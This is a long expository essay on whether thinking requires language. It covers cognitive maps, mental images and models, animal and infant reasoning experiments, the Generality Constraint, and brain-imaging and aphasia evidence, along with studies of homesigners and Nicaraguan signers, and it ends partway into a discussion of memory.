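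A map combines its parts by placing markers at locations, and its content depends on which markers are where. A thinker can therefore read off how any marker relates to the others, without inferring it from separate sentences. Unlike a set of sentences, a map has no smallest part that is true or false by itself. David Lewis concluded that if minds use maps, "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", because beliefs, like the blues, are not separate items that can be counted. This fits Beck's suggestion that animals' thoughts have a format that no sentence matches exactly.

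*Why Maps are Not Propositional* (Camp, 2018) describes limits on what maps can express. A map cannot show merely that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, because the cartographer has to put that person somewhere. To show that everyone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, the cartographer can put a red-shirt marker and a gun marker together at several places and rely on the reader to assume there are no other red shirts. That assumption is reasonable for a published navigation chart, but not for a sketch of the way to a party, where drawing one petrol station beside a crucial turning doesn't mean there are no others.

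Maps also have difficulty expressing logical words such as "not" and "or". The Stanford entry on the language of thought points out that the negation of a map is not a map, and neither is the disjunction of two maps. Camp allows that a cartographer could use stripes or flashing lights to mean "either this or that". But these signs work only because someone has given them that meaning, and the way maps combine markers doesn't let them be nested without limit. It is hard to see how anyone could map "everyone carrying a gun is standing next to someone in a red shirt, and owes money to someone who was wearing a blue shirt yesterday".

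These limits apply to maps that people draw, and Camp leaves open what they imply about minds. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* warns that analogies with public sentences, pictures and maps can mislead researchers about mental formats. A rat's "map" of a maze might lack some features of a road atlas and have others that no atlas has.

### Images, models and magnitudes

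The parts of an image stand for parts of the thing it depicts. Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues (1978) asked people to memorise a map, picture it, and imagine a black dot moving from one named place to another. People took longer when the places were farther apart. Kosslyn saw this as evidence that distances in the mental image preserve distances on the map. Zenon Pylyshyn replied that people might instead be using tacit knowledge, such as that longer journeys take more time, without any picture-like representation.

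If Kosslyn is right, a thinker can learn something by turning or scanning a mental image, such as that the letter A contains a triangle. But it is hard to leave details out of an image. The part of an image that represents a pink square as pink also represents it as square, and a picture of a bottle normally shows the bottle with a particular shape. An image of an empty table does not distinguish "there is no apple here" from "there is no pear here".

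The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that people reason with *mental models*, each of which represents one way things could be. Someone who hears that the keys are in the car or the kitchen builds a model for each possibility and discards any that later evidence rules out. A conclusion follows if it holds in every model that remains. People can therefore do some logical reasoning with models instead of symbols, but the number of models grows quickly with the number of choices. Three independent choices between two places give eight models, and a thinker who cannot hold eight in mind will make mistakes. To represent explicitly that the keys are *not* in the car, a model also needs some mark for "not", which makes it less like a picture.

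Approximate magnitudes are simpler still. Many animals can tell roughly how many things there are without counting. In a standard model, the brain represents a number *n* by a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next around *n*, with a spread *w* × *n*. The chance of correctly judging which of two numbers, *m* and *n*, is larger is then

*P* = Φ( |*m* − *n*| / (*w* √(*m*² + *n*²)) )

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a value. If *w* is 0.2, the creature will be right about 99% of the time with 8 and 16, and equally often with 80 and 160, but only about 58% of the time with 16 and 17. It can compare magnitudes and add them roughly. It cannot represent exactly seventeen, and a magnitude by itself does not say whether it is a number of seeds or of rivals, so some other representation has to supply that.

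### Finding food in one of two cups

In 1615 the scholar John Preston argued before King James at Cambridge that dogs use logic. As Aberdein recounts, Preston described a hound that has it in mind that the hare went one of two ways, smells that it did not go the first way, and runs off along the second. This inference, "A or B, not A, so B", is called *disjunctive syllogism*. The example goes back to the Stoic logician Chrysippus.

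Psychologists now test this kind of reasoning with cups. An experimenter hides food in one of two cups behind a screen, brings both into view, and shows the animal that cup A is empty. Suppose the animal thinks in Mentalese. While the screen is up, it stores the sentence FOOD IN A OR FOOD IN B. When it sees the empty cup, it adds NOT (FOOD IN A). A built-in operation takes sentences of the form "X or Y" and "not X" and produces Y, here FOOD IN B, so the animal reaches for cup B. The operation would work the same way if X and Y were about hares.

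Rescorla (2009), in *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition*, argues that probabilistic reasoning over maps explains the dog's behaviour equally well. Applied to the cups with some invented numbers, the idea is that the animal has two maps of the scene, one with a food marker at cup A and one with a food marker at cup B, and gives each a probability of one half. It then sees cup A apparently empty. If the food were in B, cup A would certainly look empty. If the food were in A, there might be a 5% chance of overlooking it. By Bayes's rule,

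*P*(B | A looks empty) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95

The animal reaches for cup B because the map with food there is now far more probable, and neither map contains a symbol for "or" or "not". In *Cognitive maps and the language of thought*, Rescorla points to computer models of robot navigation that calculate with maps in this way. He takes them to show that a process can be rational without logically structured representations.

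A defender of Mentalese might answer that an animal with two alternative maps already has a disjunction. In a sense it does, since the probabilities it assigns to the maps add up to one, so when one falls the other rises. But "or" is then a feature of how the animal uses its maps and not a part of any vehicle. Fodor allowed that a thinker can follow a rule of inference without representing the rule, and the animal similarly seems to treat its maps as alternatives without representing "or". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues note that the symbols joined by OR might themselves be maps, so a mixed system is also possible.

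#### What animals and infants do

When a reward is hidden in one of two cups, A and B, and A is shown to be empty, many species choose B, and so do children of about two. But there is an easier way to succeed than inferring that the reward must be in B. Mody and Carey (2016) suggested that a child might think "maybe there is a reward in A" and, separately, "maybe there is a reward in B". After seeing that A is empty, the child would then drop the first thought and act on the second, without becoming any surer of it.

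They therefore used four cups. The experimenter hides one reward in A or B and another in C or D, then shows that A is empty. A child who treats each cup as a separate possibility can rule out A but has no reason to prefer B to C or D. A child who makes the inference knows that B must hold a reward, while C and D each have an even chance. Children of two and a half, who pass with two cups, failed with four, while three-year-olds and five-year-olds succeeded.

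Animals have succeeded too. In *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot* (2018), the psychologist Irene Pepperberg and her colleagues gave a parrot named Griffin a modified version of the task, with cashews as the reward. According to Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, he chose the certain cup on nearly every trial, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, and did better than five-year-old children. Olive baboons had more moderate success. Since younger children fail, success may depend on memory or patience as well as logic. The task requires keeping track of four cups and two hidden objects, and animals that do better than children at it tend to have better visual memory.

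Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) tested twelve-month-olds by watching their eyes. The infants saw two objects, such as a snake and a ball, go behind screens. One then went into a cup, but the infants could not see which. When the snake appeared from behind its screen, the infants could work out that the ball was in the cup. When the experimenter revealed the object, their looking times suggested that they had expected the ball. Their pupils had also widened, and their eyes had moved to the hidden object, when the inference became possible. Adults doing the task showed the same pattern.

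Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think these results together favour disjunctive syllogism in Mentalese. The four-cup results count against unconnected "maybes", but not against probabilities on maps. The two rewards have four possible arrangements, AC, AD, BC and BD, each with a probability of one quarter. Once the creature sees that cup A is empty, only BC and BD remain, each with a probability of one half. Cup B has a reward in both arrangements, while C and D each have a reward in only one, so the creature should choose B, the same choice it would make by disjunctive syllogism. The eye movements suggest that infants and adults do something similar, but adults might also be working with images or models.

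Engelmann and colleagues (2021) gave chimpanzees two boxes, one with a reward inside, and a rope to get at each. The chimpanzees usually made the extra effort to pull both ropes when the boxes were opaque, but pulled only one when they were transparent. This suggests that chimpanzees can keep two possibilities in mind at once, an ability that some psychologists had doubted young children show in similar tasks. But the chimpanzees might instead have given each box a probability of one half, which would also lead them to pull both ropes.

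Measuring how confident an animal is would not help much either, because a creature could attach probabilities to Mentalese sentences as easily as to maps. Finding an animal that makes the same inference about things no map can show would be more informative. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite a step in that direction, in which infants who had learned that a person preferred one toy to another looked longer when the person reached for the other one. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, argues that researchers who test animals for deduction need to distinguish logic from reasoning. An animal can make a choice that agrees with a valid argument without working through the argument.

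There is a similar dispute about *transitive inference*. Many animals that have learned to prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E will choose B over D when they first see the two together. They may have placed all five in order on a mental line, which would be a very simple map, or the training may have made them associate B more strongly with reward than D. Allen (2006) observes that associative accounts fit the five-item task, but that it is unclear how well they extend to monkeys that live with dozens of ranked companions.

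### The Generality Constraint

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition on thought that is often applied to maps and animals. According to his *Generality Constraint* (1982), anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, a child who can think that the cat is hungry and that the neighbour is tall can also think that the neighbour is hungry. Evans reasoned that thinking "*a* is F" uses two abilities, thinking of *a* and thinking of something as F, and that each can be used in other thoughts.

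Maps meet the condition for anything that their markers and locations cover. If a map can show a well in the valley and a mill on the ridge, it can also show the mill in the valley. However, the way a map represents one thing restricts what else it can represent. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* illustrates this with contour lines. Once the closeness of the lines stands for the steepness of the land, a cartographer cannot also use it for something unrelated. Sentences have hardly any such restriction. For example, "the mill owes money to the ridge" is grammatical even though a mill cannot owe money.

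Animals may be in much the same position as maps. A jay that can represent worms as buried in one place and nuts in another can probably also represent the reverse, and an experimenter could test this by swapping the foods. A baboon may be able to think of any member of her troop as outranking any other. It is less clear whether she could think of a leopard as outranking her sister. She has no use for that thought, so the fact that she never acted on it would be poor evidence that she can't have it.

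Evans limited the Generality Constraint to predicates that suit the subject, so it does not require people to be able to think nonsense. This makes it harder to use against animals, because anyone doing so must say how wide the range of suitable combinations has to be. A strict reading would exclude creatures whose thoughts recombine only within one domain, such as places or ranks. Schwartz and Fresco (2025), in *Mapping content*, argue that the cognitive maps of mammals are non-conceptual and so unlike beliefs and desires. Even if they are right, the maps still represent where things are and can be inaccurate. The constraint seems more useful as a measure of how flexible a creature's thinking is than as a test of whether it thinks.

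### Bermúdez on thoughts about thoughts

Bermúdez (2007) argues that many animals think, but that only language users can think about thoughts. On his view, this limit would apply however flexible a creature's maps were. He defends it in *The Limits of Thinking Without Words*, a chapter from his book *Thinking Without Words*, first published in 2003.

Suppose a woman believes that a bridge is safe and asks herself whether she has good reason to believe it. Bermúdez starts from the premise that she must then think about her belief. He claims that she can do this only if the belief has a vehicle that she can hold consciously in mind and whose structure shows how the belief bears on other thoughts. The sentences of Mentalese, if there are any, operate below awareness. People can be aware of maps and images, but the structure of these doesn't show logical relations. That leaves the sentences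 of a public language, so he concludes that a creature without one cannot think about thoughts.

If this is right, a dog can stop believing that the cat is in the oak when it sees the cat elsewhere, but it cannot consider whether its evidence was any good. It can want food but cannot wish that it wanted food less. Bermúdez allows that the dog might recognise what another animal sees and is trying to get, though not what that animal believes.

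The requirement for a suitable vehicle is open to doubt. People often think about thoughts without having a vehicle for them in view, as when someone wonders what a friend was thinking just before she burst into tears. Bermúdez could reply that this is not enough for judging whether a thought is justified. That seems fair, but attributing a belief to someone may not require judging its justification. Maps can contain other maps, as in Camp's example of computer maps of cities in which the icon for a building opens into a map of the interior. A chimpanzee's own map might show food in a new cup, while a smaller map linked to a rival still shows it in the old one. If the chimpanzee used the smaller map to predict where the rival would mistakenly search, it would be doing much of what people do when they attribute a false belief.

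Bermúdez also has to rule out every alternative to public sentences as a means of reflection. A person might lay out an argument as a diagram with arrows from reasons to conclusions, or invent private tokens for the same purpose. If Bermúdez counts any system that can display logical relations as a language, he shows only that reflection needs something with the structure of a language, not that it needs a public language.

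Finally, a person can have a sentence in mind without having the thought it expresses. The words "the bridge is safe" help the woman to reflect only if she understands them. Carruthers had to deal with this difficulty when he developed his account of conscious thinking.

### Carruthers on inner speech

In *The involvement of language in conscious thinking*, a chapter of his 1996 book, Carruthers proposed that much conscious human thinking consists of imagined sentences, including thinking about cats and bridges. This is a stronger claim about humans than Bermúdez made, but Carruthers claimed less about other organisms, which he thought might be able to reflect on their thoughts by some other means.

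Carruthers started from evidence that imagination reuses the systems for perception. People who count the right-hand corners of an imagined letter F find it harder to answer by pointing than by speaking. When they count the nouns in a sentence they have just heard, speaking is harder. He suggested that people think consciously by using the language system in a similar way. For example, someone can imagine the sentence "The world is getting warmer", hold it briefly in short-term memory, and then respond with "That thought may have been too hasty".

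A person can imagine a sentence without having the thought it expresses. Someone can run through a French sentence in their head without understanding it, or imagine a squeaky voice saying "Grass is purple" without believing that grass is purple. Carruthers replied to the first problem that people normally hear a sentence in their own language as already having a meaning, and that imagined sentences also come with a meaning. To the second, he replied that an imagined sentence is a judgement if it has the right causes and effects, for instance if it answers a question and the thinker then stores its content as a belief. He admitted that he did not know what gives some imagined sentences these causes and effects.

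His views then changed twice. By 2002 he held that sentences combine information from specialised systems. For example, "it's to the left of the blue wall" can combine the shape of a room with the colour of its walls, which he thought separate systems might handle. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argued that people know their own judgements and decisions only by interpreting evidence, including their inner speech, much as they interpret what other people say. In *The Centered Mind* (2015), he developed this view and denied that judgements and decisions are ever conscious.

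Suppose a man says to himself "I'll go to the bank today". On Carruthers's later view, this sentence leads him to the bank only if he also believes he has decided to go and wants to do what he has decided, and neither that belief nor that desire is a sentence in his head. Inner speech can still remind him of the errand or prompt him to think about it again. In the 1996 chapter, Carruthers had already conceded that a thinker must sometimes interpret an imagined sentence to find out whether it expresses a judgement. By 2011 he thought this was always necessary.

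## Evidence from people who reason without language

Carruthers proposed in 1996 that much conscious thinking consists of imagined sentences. If so, people who lose their language should lose much of their ability to reason, and the brain's language areas should be active while healthy people reason. Logic is a good test of both predictions because premises and conclusions look more like a series of sentences than most thinking does.

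Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, tested both. The senior researcher was Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the Scientific American interview *You Don't Need Words to Think*, she recalls starting with a strong intuition that complex thought depends on language.

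### The language network during logical reasoning

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood flow, which rises and falls with brain activity. Kean and colleagues scanned 29 adults and first located each person's *language network*. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, describe this as a set of connected areas in the left hemisphere that respond to word meanings and grammar, whether people are listening, reading, watching sign language, speaking or writing. To find it, Kean's team had participants read sentences and strings of nonwords, and looked for areas that responded more to the sentences.

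Seventeen participants then tried to discover rules that changed one list of numbers into another. For example, a rule that copies the last number to the front turns 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. Participants typed their answer for each new list and learned whether it was right. After eight problems, they saw a diagram of the rule and applied it to two more lists. Comparing the two stages separates finding a rule from using it.

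Twenty-three participants judged whether conclusions followed from premises. In one pair of problems, the first premise was that if a certain block is large, it isn't yellow. The easy version added the premise that the block was large, and the conclusion was that it wasn't yellow. The hard version added the premise that the block was yellow, and the conclusion was that it wasn't large. Half the problems used invented words, as in "If the tep is ag". Finally, seventeen participants looked at four geometric pictures and picked the one that did not belong. In the easy version they only had to spot a different shape, but in the hard version they had to work out a rule.

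The table gives the language network's average response as a percentage change in the signal.

| Task | Response to the easier condition | Extra response to the harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading nonwords, then sentences | 0.74 | 1.55 |
| Applying a number rule, then finding one | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Easy, then hard deductions | 1.94 | −0.04 |
| Easy, then hard picture puzzles | −0.22 | 0.15 |

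The language network's extra response was statistically significant for finding a number rule (*p* = 0.02), but not for hard deductions or hard picture puzzles. The extra response to finding a rule was only about a sixth as large as the extra response to sentences. Even while participants were searching for rules, their language networks responded no more than they did to meaningless strings of letters. Participants may sometimes have named a candidate rule to themselves, such as "reverse". This would explain a small response without implying that they found the rule by talking to themselves, though the scans can't confirm it.

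The deduction results are harder to interpret because participants had to read the problems, and the language network responded strongly to both easy and hard ones. Subtracting one response from the other removes anything the two conditions share, so it might hide the network's role if people drew both kinds of inference in English. But the network responded about as strongly to sentences of similar length that contained no logical problem, so deduction produced no apparent increase beyond the response to reading.

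The harder problems were difficult enough to produce brain responses. Participants were slower and less accurate on the hard deductions and picture puzzles than on the easy ones. Finding number rules and solving hard picture puzzles strongly engaged the *multiple demand network*, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that respond to many kinds of difficult task. The hard deductions did not engage this network more than the easy deductions did, but they produced a stronger response in some other frontal and parietal areas. Kean and colleagues accept that functional MRI could miss a very brief use of the language network, which electrodes inside the brain might detect.

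### Two people with profound aphasia

A scan can show that a brain area is active during a task, but not that the task requires it. So Kean and colleagues also tested two men, S.A. (78) and G.S. (50), with extensive damage to the language areas on the left side of the brain. Both scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They had great difficulty working out who had splashed whom in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin".

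The men wrote their answers to the number task on paper. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from those of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. G.S. also drew diagrams of some rules, including one that reversed the order of the numbers. On a standard test that involves choosing the missing picture in a pattern, S.A. solved 25 of 30 problems and G.S. solved 26. These scores were 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages, which would put them ahead of roughly 99% and 96% of their peers.

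The picture scores are the more persuasive of the two results. S.A. did much better than most people his age, which is hard to explain if the task relied on an ability he had almost entirely lost. The other result is weaker because comparing one patient with a small control group can easily miss a moderate impairment, and S.A. failed to find six rules.

Kean and colleagues acknowledge that two patients are very few, but reply that such severe aphasia is rare and that patients with milder aphasia would be less informative because they might reason with whatever language they had left. They also discuss the limited range of tasks. The two men could not attempt the deduction problems, which consisted of sentences, and their picture puzzles required guessing at rules as well as some deduction. The evidence that purely deductive reasoning does not depend on language therefore comes only from the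 healthy participants. Kean and colleagues call for deductive tests that use no words, and for problems set in more realistic situations.

The scans and the patient studies make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A defender of the medium claim might suggest that healthy people reason in words and that these two men had learned another way. S.A. certainly had time to learn, since he had taken part in research for more than three decades. Such learning would explain the patients' success, but not why the language networks of healthy people responded so little to the number and picture tasks.

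The study's results don't show that people have a "language of thought", although its title mentions one. The results would fit just as well if someone discovered a number rule by picturing the digits changing places. Kean and colleagues think a language of thought that also encodes probabilities is perhaps the most promising of the theories on which people reason with abstract symbols. But they also discuss mental models and stored templates of familiar situations, and leave it to future imaging studies to help decide between these accounts.

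### The wider case against thinking in words

Fedorenko and colleagues argue that adults do not need language for any form of thinking tested so far. They cite people with severe aphasia who can do mathematics, plan, navigate, reason about causes, and judge what someone else believes. In healthy people, the language network shows little activity during arithmetic, working memory tests, reading computer code, and thinking about other minds.

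Some of these results challenge narrower versions of the medium claim. Some people can still calculate after losing most of their grammar, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that inner speech is the only medium for concepts of whole numbers. Fedorenko and colleagues think the findings undermine the proposal, defended by Carruthers in 2002, that people use language to combine information from different mental systems.

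Bermúdez's claim that thinking about thoughts requires public sentences faces a similar difficulty. Kean and colleagues cite a patient, studied by Apperly and colleagues (2006), who had severely impaired grammar but could reason about what one person believes another person believes. However, the patient might have used single words as labels, and attributing a belief is easier than assessing whether it is justified.

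Fedorenko and colleagues add that people can retain language when their reasoning is impaired, as in some cases of schizophrenia or brain damage, and that some people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have near-typical language despite intellectual disabilities. This shows that language is not enough for good reasoning. It is little evidence for or against the claim that language is the medium of thought, because a person might think in sentences and still reason badly. The relevant evidence for that claim comes from people who reason well with hardly any language.

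Words may still be useful, even though these people can reason without them. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that "nine" is a compact way to represent nine objects, but point out that "9" is too. Kean and colleagues similarly suggest that words, digits and diagrams can all help people store intermediate results outside the reasoning process. This fits the example of mental addition, in which silently saying "six" serves the same purpose as writing it down.

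#### Damage, interference and early learning

Several studies of aphasia have found that people with worse language also tend to do worse on reasoning tasks. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke can easily damage both the language areas and nearby areas that support other abilities, so the two impairments can occur together even if reasoning doesn't depend on language. It is harder to explain how a patient with very little language could reason normally if reasoning did depend on language, so such cases deserve more weight than the correlation.

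Other critics point to experiments on *verbal interference*, in which people do a task while repeating words or syllables. If this makes them worse at the task, they may have been using words to do it, but doing two things at once is usually difficult anyway. If repeating syllables lowers people's scores on a puzzle by ten points, and tapping an equally demanding rhythm lowers them by nine, the experiment shows that the puzzle requires attention but gives little evidence that it requires words.

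Kean and colleagues say that a good experiment on verbal distraction needs a nonverbal distraction that is equally hard, a reliably larger effect from the verbal one, and evidence that the nonverbal one interferes with something else. Many experiments do not meet these conditions. Another problem is that repeating syllables mainly occupies brain areas that control and perceive speech, rather than those that handle meaning and grammar.

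The last point also applies to experiments in which verbal interference has no effect. Chess players recalled positions just as well when they could not rehearse words silently. This suggests they didn't need an inner voice, but the interference may have left their language networks free to do other things. The scans are better evidence about the language network because they measure it directly.

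The most important limitation is that S.A. and G.S. spoke normally for decades before their injuries. They may have needed language to learn to reason, but not to keep reasoning afterward. Kean and colleagues accept this and say that their study does not address how children learn to reason. They add that someone who learns a concept through language need not think in language, just as someone who learns a concept by looking need not think in pictures.

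The evidence from these men therefore counts heavily against the medium claim for these kinds of reasoning, but it leaves the acquisition claim open. It also does little to weaken the possession claim, since Davidson could say that the men's earlier conversations gave them what thinking requires. Evidence about these last two claims has to come from people who never had much language.

### Exact number without number words

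Most deaf children have hearing parents, and some grow up without usable access to a spoken or signed language. Many invent gestures, called *homesign*, to communicate with their families. Fedorenko and colleagues note that people deprived of language can still learn mathematics and reason about causes and relations, though some kinds of reasoning develop late.

Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, studied four adult homesigners in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29. They had paid jobs and lived among people who counted routinely, but they knew neither Spanish nor Nicaraguan Sign Language. For comparison, the researchers tested four hearing Spanish speakers who had not been to school and two deaf people fluent in American Sign Language. All four homesigners could recognise money and compare its value; for instance, they could tell that a 20-unit bill was worth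 more than a 10-unit one.

In one task, the homesigners looked at cards showing different numbers of objects and held up fingers to show how many. They made no mistakes with one, two or three objects. For larger sets they were right only 44% of the time, even though they could look for as long as they liked. Both comparison groups did well because they could count. When a card appeared for only a second or two, the hearing group dropped to 34% on the larger sets, close to the homesigners' 31%. So the homesigners seem to have estimated about as well as the hearing speakers, but had no reliable way to be exact.

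To test whether the homesigners had simply not understood that she wanted an exact answer, the experimenter put between 3 and 20 objects in a box and held up that number of fingers. She then took an object out, took one out and put it back, doubled the number, stirred the objects or left them alone. When the number had not changed, the homesigners gave the original gesture 97% of the time. When it had changed, they never repeated it, and they adjusted their answer in the right direction on 92.5% of trials. They apparently knew that taking away even one object calls for a different number of fingers.

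In other tasks, the homesigners had to match a number without communicating it, by putting out as many chips as the experimenter had or knocking on her fist as often as she had knocked on theirs. They were right 93% of the time for sets of up to three but only 33% for larger sets, compared with 91% and 94% for the two comparison groups on those larger sets. Their wrong answers clustered around the right one, as we would expect if they were relying on the approximate sense of number that many animals also have. They sometimes matched their fingers to objects they could see, but none of them used their fingers to keep track of the knocks, where it would have helped most.

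Spaepen and colleagues suggest that the homesigners lacked symbols for whole sets. Someone who holds up seven fingers for seven sheep may be matching a finger to each sheep, without having one sign that stands for the total. They do not conclude that only language could provide such a symbol. Written numerals, an abacus or tally marks might do so too. Language might also help in ways other than providing a counting routine.

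Later studies point more specifically to counting. *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults* (Flaherty and Senghas, 2011) gave 30 deaf and 10 hearing adults matching and counting tasks, and concluded that living in a culture that uses numbers is not enough to make someone fully numerate. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) tested 30 Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, who share a language and a culture but differ in how many number words they know. These adults could match numbers exactly only within the range they could count, and approximated beyond it.

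Gibson and Piantadosi also co-wrote the 2024 paper arguing against the idea that people think in words. The two findings are consistent, because people may have to learn a counting sequence before they can think about exactly seventeen things, and later do arithmetic without using the language network. In that case, they would need language to acquire concepts of large exact numbers but not to think with them. Even for acquiring the concepts, though, a sequence of tally marks might serve as well as a sequence of words.

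### False belief among Nicaraguan signers

Deaf signers in Nicaragua also provide evidence about whether people need language to learn that others can be mistaken. Nicaraguan Sign Language began to develop in the 1970s, when deaf children came together in special schools. The oldest signers learned an early form of it as children, and younger ones learned a richer language from them and from one another.

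Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, compared adults and adolescents from these groups in 2001 and 2003. They measured how often the signers used signs for mental states, such as thinking or knowing, and gave them a false-belief test that required little language. According to Scientific American, the test used a series of pictures in which a boy left a room and another boy moved a toy while the first was gone. The signer completed the story by choosing a picture of the returning boy looking in either the toy's old place or its new one.

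The older signers, who had learned the early form of the language, used few signs for mental states and generally failed the test. The younger signers did better. Over the next two years, some of the older signers improved their language, and their understanding of false beliefs improved too. These adults had spent decades among other people, so ordinary social experience had evidently not been enough, and immaturity is unlikely to explain their earlier failures. But nobody randomly assigned them to learn more signs. Those who learned more may also have had more conversations, and it is hard to separate the effects of vocabulary, grammar and conversation with this design.

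Studies of homesigners make it less likely that the signers failed for some unrelated reason. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports that adult homesigners with at least 25 years of life experience could work out what another person sees, but had a limited understanding of false beliefs. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* describes homesigners as readily engaging with both friends and strangers, rather than socially withdrawn. *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* (Tager-Flusberg, 2011) cautions against equating success on these tests with the whole ability to understand other people, and the homesigners illustrate why.

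According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, deaf children whose language is delayed also begin to understand false beliefs late, even on tests that require hardly any words. Their vocabulary and their grasp of sentences that contain another sentence, such as "she thinks the toy is in the box", both predict how well they do.

Some evidence points the other way. The review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of deaf young adults in which the age they learned to sign did not predict their scores on harder tests of reasoning about minds. However, the tests were probably in writing, so the scores may partly reflect reading ability.

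Apperly's patient could reason about false beliefs after losing most of a previously normal grammar. The Nicaraguan adults, who had never had a fully developed language, mostly could not until they learned more language. These findings suggest that language helps people learn to think about beliefs, and that they can then do so without much language. The homesigners also seem to have beliefs without a full concept of false belief, which is inconsistent with Davidson's main argument.

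Homesigners are not a clean test of the possession claim, though, because homesign may count as a language. A homesigner describes events to relatives, who understand at least some of it, and the gestures have some structure. A better test would be someone who had no such system. Neuroanthropology's *Life without language* recounts Susan Schaller's work with a deaf Mexican man she calls Ildefonso, who was 27 when she met him and, in her account, had no idea what language was. He had nevertheless found work, food and shelter. Schaller mimed for many days before he grasped that things have names. He then pointed to everything in the room and wept.

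The possession claim implies that Ildefonso had never had a thought before this, which is very hard to believe because he had managed to earn a living. But the story comes from one teacher's informal account, and nobody tested beforehand exactly what he could do. History and the border patrols had apparently made no sense to him, which suggests that much of what he lacked was information people usually get from being told.

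### Reports of wordless thinking

When asked what his thinking had been like before he learned language, Ildefonso would pull a vacant face, say that he had been stupid, and ask why anyone wanted to know about the bad time. Melville Ballard, a deaf man, said he had wondered about the origin of the world before he learned any language, but his testimony depends on a childhood memory. People who have language can at least describe an experience soon after it happens.

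Laplane's *Thought and language* (1992) describes a 58-year-old woman who suddenly could not understand her shopping list in a supermarket. She could hear the words for sugar, salt and oil in her head, but they meant nothing to her. She concluded that a migraine was starting and that she should take aspirin, although she did not yet have a headache and had never had such symptoms. When she tried to ask the way to the cafeteria, she could say little more than "Can I, can I". The difficulty passed after about fifteen minutes.

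Laplane argues that if the woman had lost words as ordinary as "sugar", she could hardly have been reasoning with "migraine" and "aspirin". This is plausible but not certain, because she seems to have understood the assistant who told her to take her time, so she had not lost all her language. Nobody examined her until the episode was over, and Laplane admits that the woman could not say precisely whether she had lost her inner speech. The case is more convincing as an example of words without thought, since "sugar" was still running through her head when it meant nothing to her.

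Hurlburt has tried to make such reports more reliable with a method called Descriptive Experience Sampling. Volunteers note their thoughts whenever they hear a bleep, then discuss their notes with a trained interviewer within about a day. The short delay leaves less time to forget or embellish.

Hurlburt found that people often report what he calls *unsymbolized thinking*, a definite thought with no words, images or other symbols in it. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) describe a woman who was wondering whether a friend would arrive in his car or his truck. She knew exactly what she was wondering, but reported no inner words and no picture of either vehicle. In a study of 30 students by Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), unsymbolized thinking occurred in about 22% of sampled moments and inner speech in about 26%. Individuals differed greatly, and inner speech was much less common than Hurlburt's earlier,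 smaller studies had suggested.

The volunteers giving these reports may overlook faint or fragmentary words, and the interviews may lead them towards Hurlburt's categories. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who wrote a book with Hurlburt debating the method, doubts that people can describe even their current experience accurately. Hurlburt can reply that many volunteers start out convinced that they think only in words, and are surprised to find thoughts without any. That expectation should have led them to report too much inner speech.

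Alternatively, Carruthers suggests, the woman's mind may have quickly and unconsciously inferred from her situation what she was probably wondering, so she seemed to be aware of a wordless thought when she was really interpreting herself. This is possible, but then her sense of wondering about the truck still did not come from hearing a sentence, and a wordless process still had to work out what she was thinking.

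If the reports are accurate, they count against the view that *conscious* thinking always takes place in imagined sentences. They can't rule out unconscious sentences, because people wouldn't notice those. The scans and the people with aphasia provide much better evidence on that question.

Reports about inner speech can be useful if they predict what people can do. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those who reported little were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed. They were no worse at switching between tasks, which some psychologists had thought people do by silently prompting themselves.

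The group differences suggest that the questionnaire answers reflect something real. But people who report little inner speech may still have some, and a group difference does not show that a weaker inner voice caused the poorer memory. Hearing how a word sounds also helps with both tasks on which the groups differed. This is roughly what we would expect if inner speech mostly keeps the sounds of words available, as in mental addition, while much of the thinking happens in some other way.

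## The difference between a memory and a claim to remember

Ildefonso and Ballard both described from memory what their minds had been like before they learned a language. Whether such descriptions are good evidence depends on how remembering something is related to saying that one remembers it. A *memory-claim* is an assertion that one remembers, so it needs words or some other sign, though the memory itself may not.

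### Retaining, seeming, believing and asserting

Suppose a forty-year-old woman fell into a canal when she was six. She may still *retain* detailed information about the bridge and the cold, which could be accurate or inaccurate. Or she may retain only an uneasiness near water, which cannot be inaccurate because it does not represent the fall as having been any particular way. What she retains may also differ from what she later recalls, and *When remembering gets it wrong* (Bensusan, 2025) treats the relation between the two as an open question.

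The woman may also *seem to remember* the fall. An image of brown water comes to her with a feeling that this happened to her. Psychologists call the sense of mentally travelling back to an earlier event "autonoetic consciousness". The feeling is misleading if she never fell in, or if she did but the image comes from a film.

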